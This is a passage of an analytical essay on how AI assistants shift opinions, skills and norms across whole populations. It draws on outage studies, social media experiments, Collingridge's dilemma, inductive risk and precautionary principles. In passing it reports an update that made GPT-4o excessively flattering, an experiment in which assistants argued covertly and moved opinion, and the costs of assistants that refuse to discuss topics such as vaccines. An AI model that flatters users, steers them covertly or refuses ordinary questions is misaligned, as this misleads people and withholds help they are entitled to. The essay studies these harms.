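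Outages can also provide evidence on homogenization. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. During outages, small investors made 6.3 percent fewer trades, and signs of disagreement about individual stocks increased. Stocks also moved together less. A single common factor explained 11.4 percent of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0 percent at the matching times.

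This is unusually direct evidence that an assistant makes a whole group behave more alike. He inferred disagreement from unusual trading volume, however, and could not observe anyone's questions or beliefs. Some investors may have switched to another assistant, in which case the true effect is larger.

Investors may trade more alike because they share better information or a mistake. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall briefly and then recover after small investors sold heavily, which suggests overreaction. But *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025), which also used outages, found that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

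An outage lasts minutes or hours, so people's skills and norms barely change during it. Researchers can use an outage to measure what the assistant contributes to people who have already adapted to it, but not to learn how those people would think or behave if they had never had an assistant.

### Asking people again and again

A repeated survey can run for decades, and its results include the effects people have on one another. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users for a study of emotional well-being, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) combined data on how people used ChatGPT with a randomized trial of different versions of the model. The combination helps because a link between heavy use and loneliness in the survey could mean that heavy use makes people lonelier or that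 lonely people use an assistant more.

Researchers in the Estonian study combine chat logs with standardized tests and track changes in persistence and motivation. OpenAI developed the measurement tools with Tartu and Stanford after a trial of ChatGPT's study mode with over 300 college students. Students offered study mode scored about 15 percent higher in microeconomics than the control group, but the groups' neuroscience scores did not clearly differ. OpenAI concluded that little can be learned from one exam about whether such gains last or whether persistence and creativity suffer.

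A national survey also needs many participants to detect a slow change quickly. Suppose an assistant moves opinion on a yes-or-no question by half a point a year. If researchers survey 2,000 people every year and compare the latest survey with the first, they will need almost nine years for an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift. With 20,000 people they need just under three years, and with 200,000 less than one. However large the survey, they still need to compare places or people with a different policy to tell the assistant's influence from that of an election or a recession.

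Research on AI in education is speeding up. SCALE Initiative's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in its March edition. Five of the new studies are the first in the count to take place in US schools. Most evidence still covers short periods. In March, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) reported that no study had followed people long enough to establish the lasting effects on learning.

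### What happened with social media

Researchers have studied social media in this way for twenty years. The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when outside academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested two changes to people's feeds, and Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested a third. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to leave a platform for the six weeks before the election and compared them with people who left for only one week.

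| Change | People | Length | Effect on political polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook shows posts in order of time | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Instagram shows posts in order of time | About 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook removes reshared posts | About 23,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| Facebook shows about a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 | 3 months | None detected |
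| People leave Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks | None detected |
| People leave Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks | None detected |

The changes did affect other things. For example, people whose feeds had no reshared posts knew less about the news, as did people who left Facebook.

Earlier deactivation studies had found effects on attitudes, but not always in the same direction. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Participants' political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations and their well-being rose by 0.09. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues (2021) found that people who left Facebook for a week thought worse of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. Even the effect of a person's own use may therefore depend on the country and the year.

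Critics object that changing one person's feed cannot show what a platform does to a society. If Facebook's ranking favors angry posts, newspapers may write angrier headlines and candidates may give angrier speeches. Someone with a chronological feed still reads those headlines and votes for those candidates. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not hold if the whole platform changed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) added that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison group did not have Facebook's usual feed either.

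*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) came closer to measuring the effect on a community. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so the study could compare colleges that had it with colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This figure includes the effects students had on one another, yet it is no larger than the gain in well-being among individuals who left Facebook in 2018. The two studies used different measures, and early Facebook had no smartphone app and, for most of the period, no news feed. Still, the similarity is a reason not to assume that effects on whole communities are always much larger than effects on individuals.

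The college study appeared about sixteen years after the last of those colleges got Facebook, too late to help anyone decide whether students should have the site.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they do, industries and habits have formed around it, which makes change slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply if they prove harmful. This idea relates to option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more.

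Changing an assistant's rule is different from undoing the rule's effects, and is usually quick. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and began withdrawing the update three days later. But users can make even changing the rule harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many people complained that they missed the old model's manner, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

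Some kinds of effects probably fade more easily than others. The word "delve" became common in podcasts and then declined within a few years. Experienced Norwegian doctors found about as many growths after giving up AI as before they had it. But drivers who lost autosteering did not start taking turns in the five rounds that followed, and a student who never learned fractions will not learn them just because the assistant starts giving hints.

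A delay of one month can determine whether a change in norms is reversible. In the earlier example of office apologies, where an assistant writes 13 percent of the staff's apologies, the share of staff who write long ones reaches 31 percent after eleven months. If the office removes the assistant then, and its former users follow their colleagues like everyone else, the short apology returns within about five months. If the office waits one more month, the share reaches 37 percent, and removing the assistant no longer brings the short apology back. An annual survey could easily miss the last chance to act, and a developer who doesn't know people's thresholds would not recognize that chance even in monthly data.

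The dilemma is less severe when a developer can learn about an effect before it becomes permanent. By releasing a default in one region six months before others, a developer might detect a change in how people write and could reverse the default before it reached everyone. Lost professional skills are harder to catch in time, because a profession may notice the loss only when its older members retire.

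### How medicine looks for late effects

Medicine has long accepted that trials before approval miss some harms. Doctors, patients and manufacturers therefore report suspected side effects to a public authority, which looks for patterns. Reports to the American vaccine database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for the group most affected, boys aged 12 to 17. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI developers learn from this system.

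A similar database could collect cases in which an assistant gave dangerous advice or encouraged a delusion. It would be less useful for aggregate effects, because nobody would report that their opinion of nuclear power had risen by half a point or that their colleagues had started to expect longer apologies. By contrast, a cluster of myocarditis cases in teenage boys after vaccination stands out because the condition is rare in that group and doctors can diagnose it.

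Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison. A prescription can be right for the patient while widespread use makes the drug less effective for everyone, and trials of individual patients don't measure that effect. Health agencies monitor resistance by regularly testing bacteria from many hospitals, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. The equivalent for assistants would be regularly measuring the opinions, unaided skills and ordinary speech of a random sample of the population.

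Antibiotic resistance also shows that a harm can outlast its cause. British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an old class of antibiotics, from about 320,000 a year in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, Livermore and colleagues, 2001) found that 40 percent of the gut bacteria tested from 1991 were resistant, compared with 46 percent from 1999. A plan to reverse resistance by cutting prescriptions would have failed over that period, though people's habits may fade faster than bacterial genes.

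### What outsiders can observe

Several researchers have proposed ways to monitor aggregate effects after release. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes tracking patterns across many conversations, such as sudden jumps in output or the same text structure in unrelated contexts. In its example, several teams at an organization use a writing assistant. The drafts all seem fine until someone compares them and finds the same narrative in every department. People would review these signals, and the system would not identify or follow individual users.

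That restriction protects privacy but limits what the system can detect. The system could show that documents are becoming more alike, but not whether a person asks for more help than they did a year ago or can still write without help. The proposal is also a framework that its authors have not yet tested on a population.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluations of whole institutions. Its example is a government agency that asks the public to comment on a new rule. Officials may take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares, but if everyone has an assistant, length and good arguments no longer show this, even if every letter is honest. Researchers could test for this by checking whether officials can still tell strongly held views from casual ones. The paper argues that existing laws, including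 the European Union's AI Act, offer only limited tools for assessing such effects.

Without a developer's permission, outsiders can already survey the public, count words in podcasts and estimate an assistant's lean by asking it thousands of questions. But they usually cannot find out which users received which version of an assistant, how often those users used it or what they asked, so outsiders cannot link a change in the population to a particular rule.

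Developers decide who gets that information. OpenAI's Learning Lab, for example, gives participating researchers access to the company's technical teams, according to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*. The 2020 election studies worked similarly, and Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, called the result "independence by permission". He judged the research rigorous but noted that Meta's staff controlled the data and knew better than the academics what it could show. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to request data from very large platforms and search engines, but this covers an assistant only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these.

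A developer could help outside researchers measure these effects without sharing any conversations. It could roll out each change to a default region by region, in random order, and publish the date and region of every change. Researchers could then compare their own surveys from before and after each change.

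## When is such a change a harm, and who has to prove it?

Suppose a developer did publish the date and region of every change, and researchers studied how one of the assistant's defaults affected a country over five years. People there rated two statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). One was that the measles vaccine prevents far more harm than it causes, and the other was that the country should tax inheritances more heavily. For both statements, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 20 points to 14 over the five years, and the researchers know exactly how much of that fall the default caused.

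The two results are identical, yet many people would welcome the change in opinion on the vaccine and worry about the change in opinion on the tax. To resolve this, people have to decide what variety of opinion is good for, because in this example there is nothing left to measure.

### What is variety good for?

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known answer in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or it may contain part of the truth that the popular one lacks. And even if the popular opinion is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the grounds for it.

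The last argument applies to the vaccine. Parents who trust it only because their assistant recommends it may have no answer when a friend sends them a frightening story about side effects. But Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and regretted only that people would lose the practice of defending them. His remedy was for teachers to confront students with the difficulties of accepted views, as Socrates did, and an assistant could do the same.

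The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) used a model to show how disagreement can help a group find the truth. Scientists in the model choose between two treatments, one that works 50 percent of the time and one that works 49.9 percent of the time. In each round, every scientist tries the treatment that looks better to them 1,000 times, then learns from their own results and those of their contacts. Groups in which each scientist hears from only two others settle on the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone hears from everyone. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can turn the whole group against the better treatment, and they don't discover the mistake because they stop trying it.

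Disagreement helps in this model only if it eventually ends. Either stubbornness or having few contacts can keep scientists disagreeing for long enough, but a group that is both very stubborn and poorly connected may never agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving teamwork keep different solutions under consideration for longer before the team reaches a consensus.

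The evidence that too much communication has misled real scientists is weak. The usual example is stomach ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid and other causes until the 1980s, when researchers found that a bacterium was mainly responsible. In the standard account, scientists gave up on the bacterial explanation because of one widely read study from 1954, which looked for bacteria in 1,180 people and found none. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed publications from the decade before that study and concluded that scientists had already abandoned the explanation. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples of communication misleading scientists will be hard to find. In the model, the advantage of limited communication also shrinks when one treatment is clearly better.

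Zollman's model still suggests that public agreement would limit what people learn about the tax more than what they learn about the vaccine. In the model, all the evidence about a treatment comes from people who use it. Medical researchers will keep monitoring the measles vaccine even if the whole public trusts it, so little knowledge would be lost. But evidence about an inheritance tax comes largely from places that have one. If voters everywhere come to favor the same policy, nobody will learn how the alternatives would have worked.

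Another argument for variety comes from a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), often summarized as "diversity trumps ability". Suppose a group wants the best of four plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and starts from one of them at random. Some experts can turn plan 1 or 2 into plan 3 but can't improve plan 3. Others can turn plan 1 into plan 2 and plan 3 into plan 4, but can't improve plan 2. Working alone, the first kind of expert ends with 3.25 points on average and the second kind with 3. Two experts of the first kind still average 3.25, because they get stuck in the same place, while one of each kind always reaches 4. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to get stuck in the same places.

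The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected that these conditions nearly guarantee the conclusion. They require, for example, that for every plan except the best one, someone in the pool can improve it. Patrick Grim and colleagues (2019) found in simulations that groups of top performers often do better when similar plans have similar values, because an expert's skill then carries over from one problem to the next.

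A bigger limitation for the inheritance tax is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on which of two plans is better. This fits officials looking for the cheapest way to collect the tax, but voters often disagree about what the tax is for. The theorem gives a reason to want many methods and ideas, but little reason to want many goals. The stronger worry about the tax is political. Elections are meant to reflect what different people want, and they do this less well if one company's default has moved millions of voters in the same direction.

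### The value of agreeing on what is true

Disagreement about facts can do harm. Measles spreads so easily that about 95 percent of people need to be immune to prevent outbreaks, so a small minority of parents who doubt the vaccine can endanger babies who are too young to get it.

For a question with a correct answer t, there is a simple way to tell whether convergence has brought people closer to it:

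Average squared error = (average opinion − t)² + variance of opinion

Suppose the evidence justifies a rating of 95 for the statement about the vaccine, and the average rating was 80 before the assistant arrived. With a standard deviation of 20, the average squared error was 15² + 20² = 625, or a typical error of 25 points. After the assistant arrives, the standard deviation falls to 14. If the average rises to 90, the typical error falls to about 15 points. If the average drops to 70, the typical error rises to about 29 points, even though variety has fallen by the same amount.

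Nobody can do this calculation for the tax, because no rating is correct independently of what people value. Researchers could do it for factual questions that partly shape opinions about the tax, such as how much money it would raise, but only if they already know the correct answer. In 1960, a developer who followed the medical consensus would have counted growing agreement about the cause of ulcers as progress, even though that consensus was wrong.

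### Does it matter how people came to agree?

One proposal is to judge convergence by how people reached it, which doesn't require knowing which view is true. Under this test, convergence is acceptable if it came from reasons people could assess, and suspect if it came from flattery, repetition or a slanted choice of facts. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It reports that people who take part in organized public discussions often move toward more moderate views, and attributes this to having to justify their opinions and hear different ones, not to pressure to conform. It argues that AI should summarize and translate arguments but leave the conclusions to citizens.

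This standard is too strict for the vaccine example. Few parents can assess a clinical trial, but by Hardwig's argument they can still reasonably trust someone who can. Supporters of the proposal could relax the standard to require only that parents can judge the source, for example by its track record.

The standard is too lenient in the tax case. An assistant could give voters three sound arguments for the tax and omit three equally sound ones against it. Every voter might assess the three arguments correctly, and all of them would still shift toward supporting the tax. A stricter standard that required people to see all the available evidence would still not guarantee a good result for the group. In Zollman's model, the scientists who share all their results reason correctly from genuine evidence but are the most likely to abandon the better treatment.

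How people came to agree is useful evidence of whether a change is harmful, but it is not conclusive. Researchers could show voters the arguments the assistant had left out. If their opinions diverged again, the earlier agreement would have depended on the omission. Researchers could also ask people for the best argument against their own view. Mill thought that someone who could not answer the other side had no good reason to prefer either opinion.

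### Compared with what?

A change is a harm only if it leaves people worse off than some alternative, and there are several alternatives to choose from. Suppose that these are the figures for the inheritance tax, where the standard deviation is now 14 points:

| Comparison | Standard deviation there | Difference with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The country before assistants existed | 16 | −12.5% |
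| The country when the default took effect | 20 | −30% |
| The country today if it had search engines and social media but no assistants | 25 | −44% |
| The country today if the developer had chosen another default | 15 | −7% |

Comparisons with the past mix the assistant's effect with everything else that has happened since. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore separate change that machines cause from change that would have happened anyway. Here, opinion would have become more varied without assistants, so the fall from 20 points to 14 understates their effect. But nearly all of that effect comes from having an assistant at all. The developer's choice of default accounts for only one point, which is the relevant figure when deciding whether to change the default.

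Knowing how varied opinion would have been without assistants does not show that this variety would have been good. Enríquez and colleagues hold social media partly responsible for growing polarization. If they are right, some of the variety that assistants removed was damage caused by social media. Experiments around the 2020 US election give some reason to doubt this explanation, since changing people's feeds had no detectable effect on polarization. Someone might also prefer the level of disagreement before social media, or in the 1960s, when most Americans watched one of three television networks. A historian could describe how varied opinion was in either period, but that would not settle whether it was varied enough.

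### Is today's level of disagreement the right one?

People may favor the present amount of disagreement only because of status quo bias. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Respondents chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable service.

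Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. People who think it would be bad to move a quantity in one direction should consider moving it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side. For most quantities, few of the possible values are better than those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

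Suppose someone objects to a default that would reduce the standard deviation of opinion on the tax from 20 points to 18. If they would welcome a default that raised it to 22, they think more disagreement would be better. If they wouldn't, they have to explain what is special about 20.

One explanation Bostrom and Ord examine is that evolution may have brought some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, close to their best value. But no comparable process has adjusted how much people disagree about taxes. According to Enríquez and colleagues, social media platforms developed to maximize the time people spend on them, which gives no reason to expect a healthy amount of disagreement.

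A better explanation is that the risks are unequal. A change might turn out better than anyone expects, so uncertainty favors the present level only if the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. This is plausible for political views. An opinion may be easier to lose than to revive, because a new generation has to learn it from people who still hold it. That would justify extra care with a default that reduces variety, but it would not show that 20 points is ideal.

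People may also object that any change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord address this with a second version of the test. Suppose a new video app is about to push the standard deviation up to 22, and a change to the assistant's default would keep it at 20. Someone who likes the present level of 20 should welcome the new default. Years later the app closes, and with the default still in place, the standard deviation drifts down to 18. If that person would not then look for a new way to divide the public, they have little reason to object to a change that would lower it to 18 today.

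The test does not affect people who welcome growing agreement about the vaccine, since most of them would regret growing disagreement and so are not especially attached to the present level. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is also weaker for large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe, and that they overlook one way to give the explanation it requires. The test also treats disagreement as a single quantity, although someone could reasonably oppose a loss of variety within parties and still want the distance between them to shrink.

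### Why users' approval cannot settle the matter

People may keep using a product only because everyone else does, so a developer may not be able to avoid these arguments by pointing out that users like the product and keep coming back. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to give up the platform for four weeks, and then how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to give it up together. The students knew that their answers might determine real payments.

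| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to quit while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need to quit if researchers ask the other students to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

Users would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram on their own, which makes both platforms look valuable. Yet the average user would pay to be rid of them if everyone else left too. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) calls this a product market trap. Each student stays to avoid missing out, and by staying makes it harder for others to leave. People who did not use the platforms were even keener to shut them down. When they were included, the average amount that students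 would pay for everyone to quit rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram. The paper found no trap for map apps, which only 5 percent of respondents wanted to see disappear.

The students who took part may have been unusually dissatisfied. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to join. Among Instagram users, 57 percent of those who joined said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 39 percent of those who refused, which is still a large minority.

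A similar conflict appears with AI. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. Parents would pay over 60 percent more when 80 percent of other teenagers used AI than when 20 percent did. Some parents also read about the experiment in which high school students did worse on a math test after losing access to AI. This hardly changed what they would pay, but 57 percent of them said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 percent of the other parents.

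These studies concern whether people use a product at all, and nobody seems to have tested an individual behavior rule in the same way. A developer could do so by asking users whether they want a default in their own assistant and whether they want it in everyone's. Many job applicants, for example, might want their own assistant to polish cover letters but not want everyone's assistant to do it.

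Even the answer to the second question would not be decisive. If five years of using an assistant have made people more favorable to the inheritance tax, they will probably find the assistant's account of the tax fair because it matches what they now believe. Their approval is then partly a result of the policy they are judging. Enríquez and colleagues add that users may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive disagreement, so a satisfied user has not necessarily had a good discussion.

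### How much evidence is enough?

Even if everyone agrees that a particular loss of variety would be a harm, in practice they will have only incomplete evidence that a default is causing it. They will need to decide when that evidence is strong enough to act on.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is sufficient. People rightly want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

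Let p be the probability that a default is harmful. Let M be the cost of missing a real harm, and F the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer changes a harmless default. Changing the default has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F/(F + M)

Suppose the developer could restore variety of opinion on the vaccine by having the assistant give more space to doubts about it. A false alarm could then lead to measles outbreaks. If a false alarm would be nine times as bad as a missed harm, the developer should act only when p is above 90 percent. For the tax, the remedy might be to present more arguments on both sides, which would do little damage if it proved unnecessary. If a missed harm would be nine times as bad as a false alarm in that case, the developer should act when p is above 10 percent. If the evidence put p at 30 percent in both cases, it would justify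 changing the default for the tax but not for the vaccine.

A burden of proof is a rule for who must supply evidence, and how much, before anyone adopts or changes a policy. If a default has a 30 percent chance of causing harm, the developer can keep it when critics must show that harm is more likely than not. The developer has to drop it if the rule instead requires proof from the developer that the probability is below 10 percent. The outcome can therefore depend on the rule even when both sides accept the same evidence. A precautionary principle is one such rule. Fairness also matters in assigning the burden, because outside critics can hardly supply evidence that developers keep to themselves.

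Standard statistical methods also contain a judgment about which mistakes are worse. The trial sizes calculated earlier allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of a miss. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who popularized this combination, justified it by treating a false alarm as roughly four times as serious as a miss. Someone who considers the two equally serious could allow a 20 percent chance of each. The trial to detect a 1-point shift would then need about 22,500 people per group instead of 39,200.

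### Should researchers just report the probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. This lets people with different values use the same finding, and it keeps researchers, whom nobody elected, from building their own view of acceptable risk into the results.

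Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that 30 percent is the right figure, and so has judged the evidence for it to be good enough. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showed that similar judgments arise much earlier in research. Her main example is a set of studies in which rats received dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the unclear slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless chemical and less likely to permit a dangerous one.

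Studies of assistants involve similar choices. In the eight-week experiment on covert argument, for example, neutral answers counted as votes against basic income. Researchers studying the inheritance tax would have to decide whether to report the variety of opinion in the whole country or within each party, and one might fall while the other rose.

Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is still useful, but limited. Researchers can publish the results under several reasonable choices, and if the results barely differ, their values have hardly affected the conclusion. But a developer also has to decide whether the assistant volunteers an opinion on the tax. A developer that does its own research chooses how to count the unclear cases and benefits if no harm is found. If it publishes only that a default had no statistically significant effect, it has already applied its own threshold. If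 it also publishes the estimate, the margin of error and the unclear cases, a regulator who is more worried about missing a real harm can apply a different threshold.

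## Is uncertainty about these effects a reason for caution?

A regulator can apply a threshold of 10 or 90 percent only to an estimated probability, and for most aggregate effects nobody has a good estimate. Suppose a developer is considering a rule under which its assistant volunteers opinions on contested questions. One sensible adviser might put the chance of lasting harm to public debate at 2 percent and another at 40. Many people think that this much ignorance is itself a reason to hold back. Their argument has four premises:

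1. The rule may have a serious effect on society.
2. That effect may be hard to reverse.
3. Nobody can rule it out in advance.
4. A less risky rule exists, and its cost is tolerable.

If all four are true, the developer should choose the less risky rule, at least until it knows more.

### Do the premises hold?

The measurements so far make the first premise look weak. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 point, and none of six large changes to people's use of social media had a detectable effect on polarization. But those trials changed what individuals experienced, so they missed most of what people pass on to one another, and even a 1-point shift can decide a close referendum. The effect may therefore be serious, though less so than the extinctions and climate damage at issue in most debates about precaution. The plausible harms here are a poorer public debate or a profession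 that has lost a skill.

The word "reverse" in the second premise is ambiguous. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every loss is irreversible in some sense, since even an afternoon spent playing tennis never comes back. Some permanent losses, such as that of a wisdom tooth, also call for no special care. He considers a harm irreversible in one sense if undoing it would be very slow or expensive, and in another if people lose something that nothing else can replace, such as a species of tiger.

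An assistant's effects could be irreversible in the first sense even though a developer can withdraw a rule within days, because withdrawing it does not bring back a skill or a norm that people lost while it was in force. If a tradition of public argument died out, the loss might even be irreversible in the second sense, though Sunstein thinks that this sense alone is not enough to decide what to do.

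The third premise is too easy to satisfy. Nobody can rule out that warm replies, or cold ones, will eventually cause a disaster, so a bare possibility of harm would count against every rule. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution, despite other disagreements, agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. A developer can meet that standard by considering only effects supported by some evidence. For example, students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did worse without it, and drivers with autosteering stopped taking turns. The idea that customer-service chatbots make people behave like robots would not qualify yet, because nobody has tested it.

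People often take the fourth premise for granted. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that a strong precautionary principle gives no direction, because regulation, inaction and every step in between create risks. An assistant that refuses to discuss vaccines leaves a worried parent to rely on what friends have posted. One that answers every hard question blandly may teach people that all answers are equally good. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That makes sense for rules against grave harm, but silence on a contested question is also a policy that applies to everyone who asks.

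Sunstein suggests that people overlook the risks of caution partly because they dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and partly because they look at one danger at a time. Developers have a further reason to overlook these risks, because newspapers report the offensive opinions a chatbot gives but not the useful answers it withholds.

His objection defeats any principle that forbids every risky option. It doesn't show that the options are equally risky, so a narrower principle could still favor one option.

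### Gardiner's and Steel's precautionary principles

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes a dilemma that critics pose for the principle. They argue that weak versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves because the precautions also carry risks.

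The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a way out in 2006. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, this rule is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

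- Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
- The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The rule about volunteering opinions may meet the first condition and perhaps the last. It probably fails the second, because people care a lot about getting useful answers. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and no developer can promise that for a policy whose effects on society are also unknown. Gardiner's principle suits a decision such as buying insurance much better than most defaults.

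Steel objects more generally that almost any sensible decision rule will recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, so Gardiner's principle gives little help with hard trade-offs. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner that draws on the practices of navigators, questions whether any single rule can capture what being careful means.

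Two rules that both sound precautionary can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case in which a lake may be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, and would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst outcome of treating the lake is −17 and the worst outcome of leaving it alone is −12. Maximin, which compares worst outcomes, therefore favors leaving it alone. The minimax regret rule compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative. Treatment could be worse by 5, if it is unnecessary or fails, and inaction by 7, if treatment would have worked, so this rule favors treatment. A developer who suspects that opinion is already becoming uniform, and is considering a remedy with side effects, faces much the same choice.

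Steel's own principle is less tied to one rule. He holds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when a threat is serious. Anyone who applies the principle must specify how much evidence is enough, how bad the harm must be and what precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportional, which Steel divides into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the cheaper of the consistent precautions.

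Suppose a developer rules out any policy for which there is "some scientific evidence of lasting harm to public debate". In one test, conversations with an assistant that favored social media shifted people's attitudes, and much of the shift remained three weeks later. That might be enough evidence to stop an assistant from volunteering opinions. The developer then has to check for similar evidence against silence. If researchers found that people who get no answer turn to worse sources and keep the false beliefs they pick up there, the standard would forbid both policies, and the developer would need a different standard.

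This requirement answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but it favors behaviors nobody has studied. Researchers have run many more experiments on what assistants tell people than on what happens when assistants decline to answer. A refusal may therefore meet the requirement only because nobody has yet collected evidence of its harm.

Steel would also let precaution influence how researchers weigh evidence. Neil Manson, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that this counts the same harm two or three times. For example, a regulator who considers a missed harm nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If researchers have already doubled their estimate to be safe, the regulator will act when the original estimate exceeds 5 percent, as if a missed harm were 19 times as bad. Researchers could avoid this by publishing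 the original estimate and any safety margin separately.

### The value of keeping a choice open

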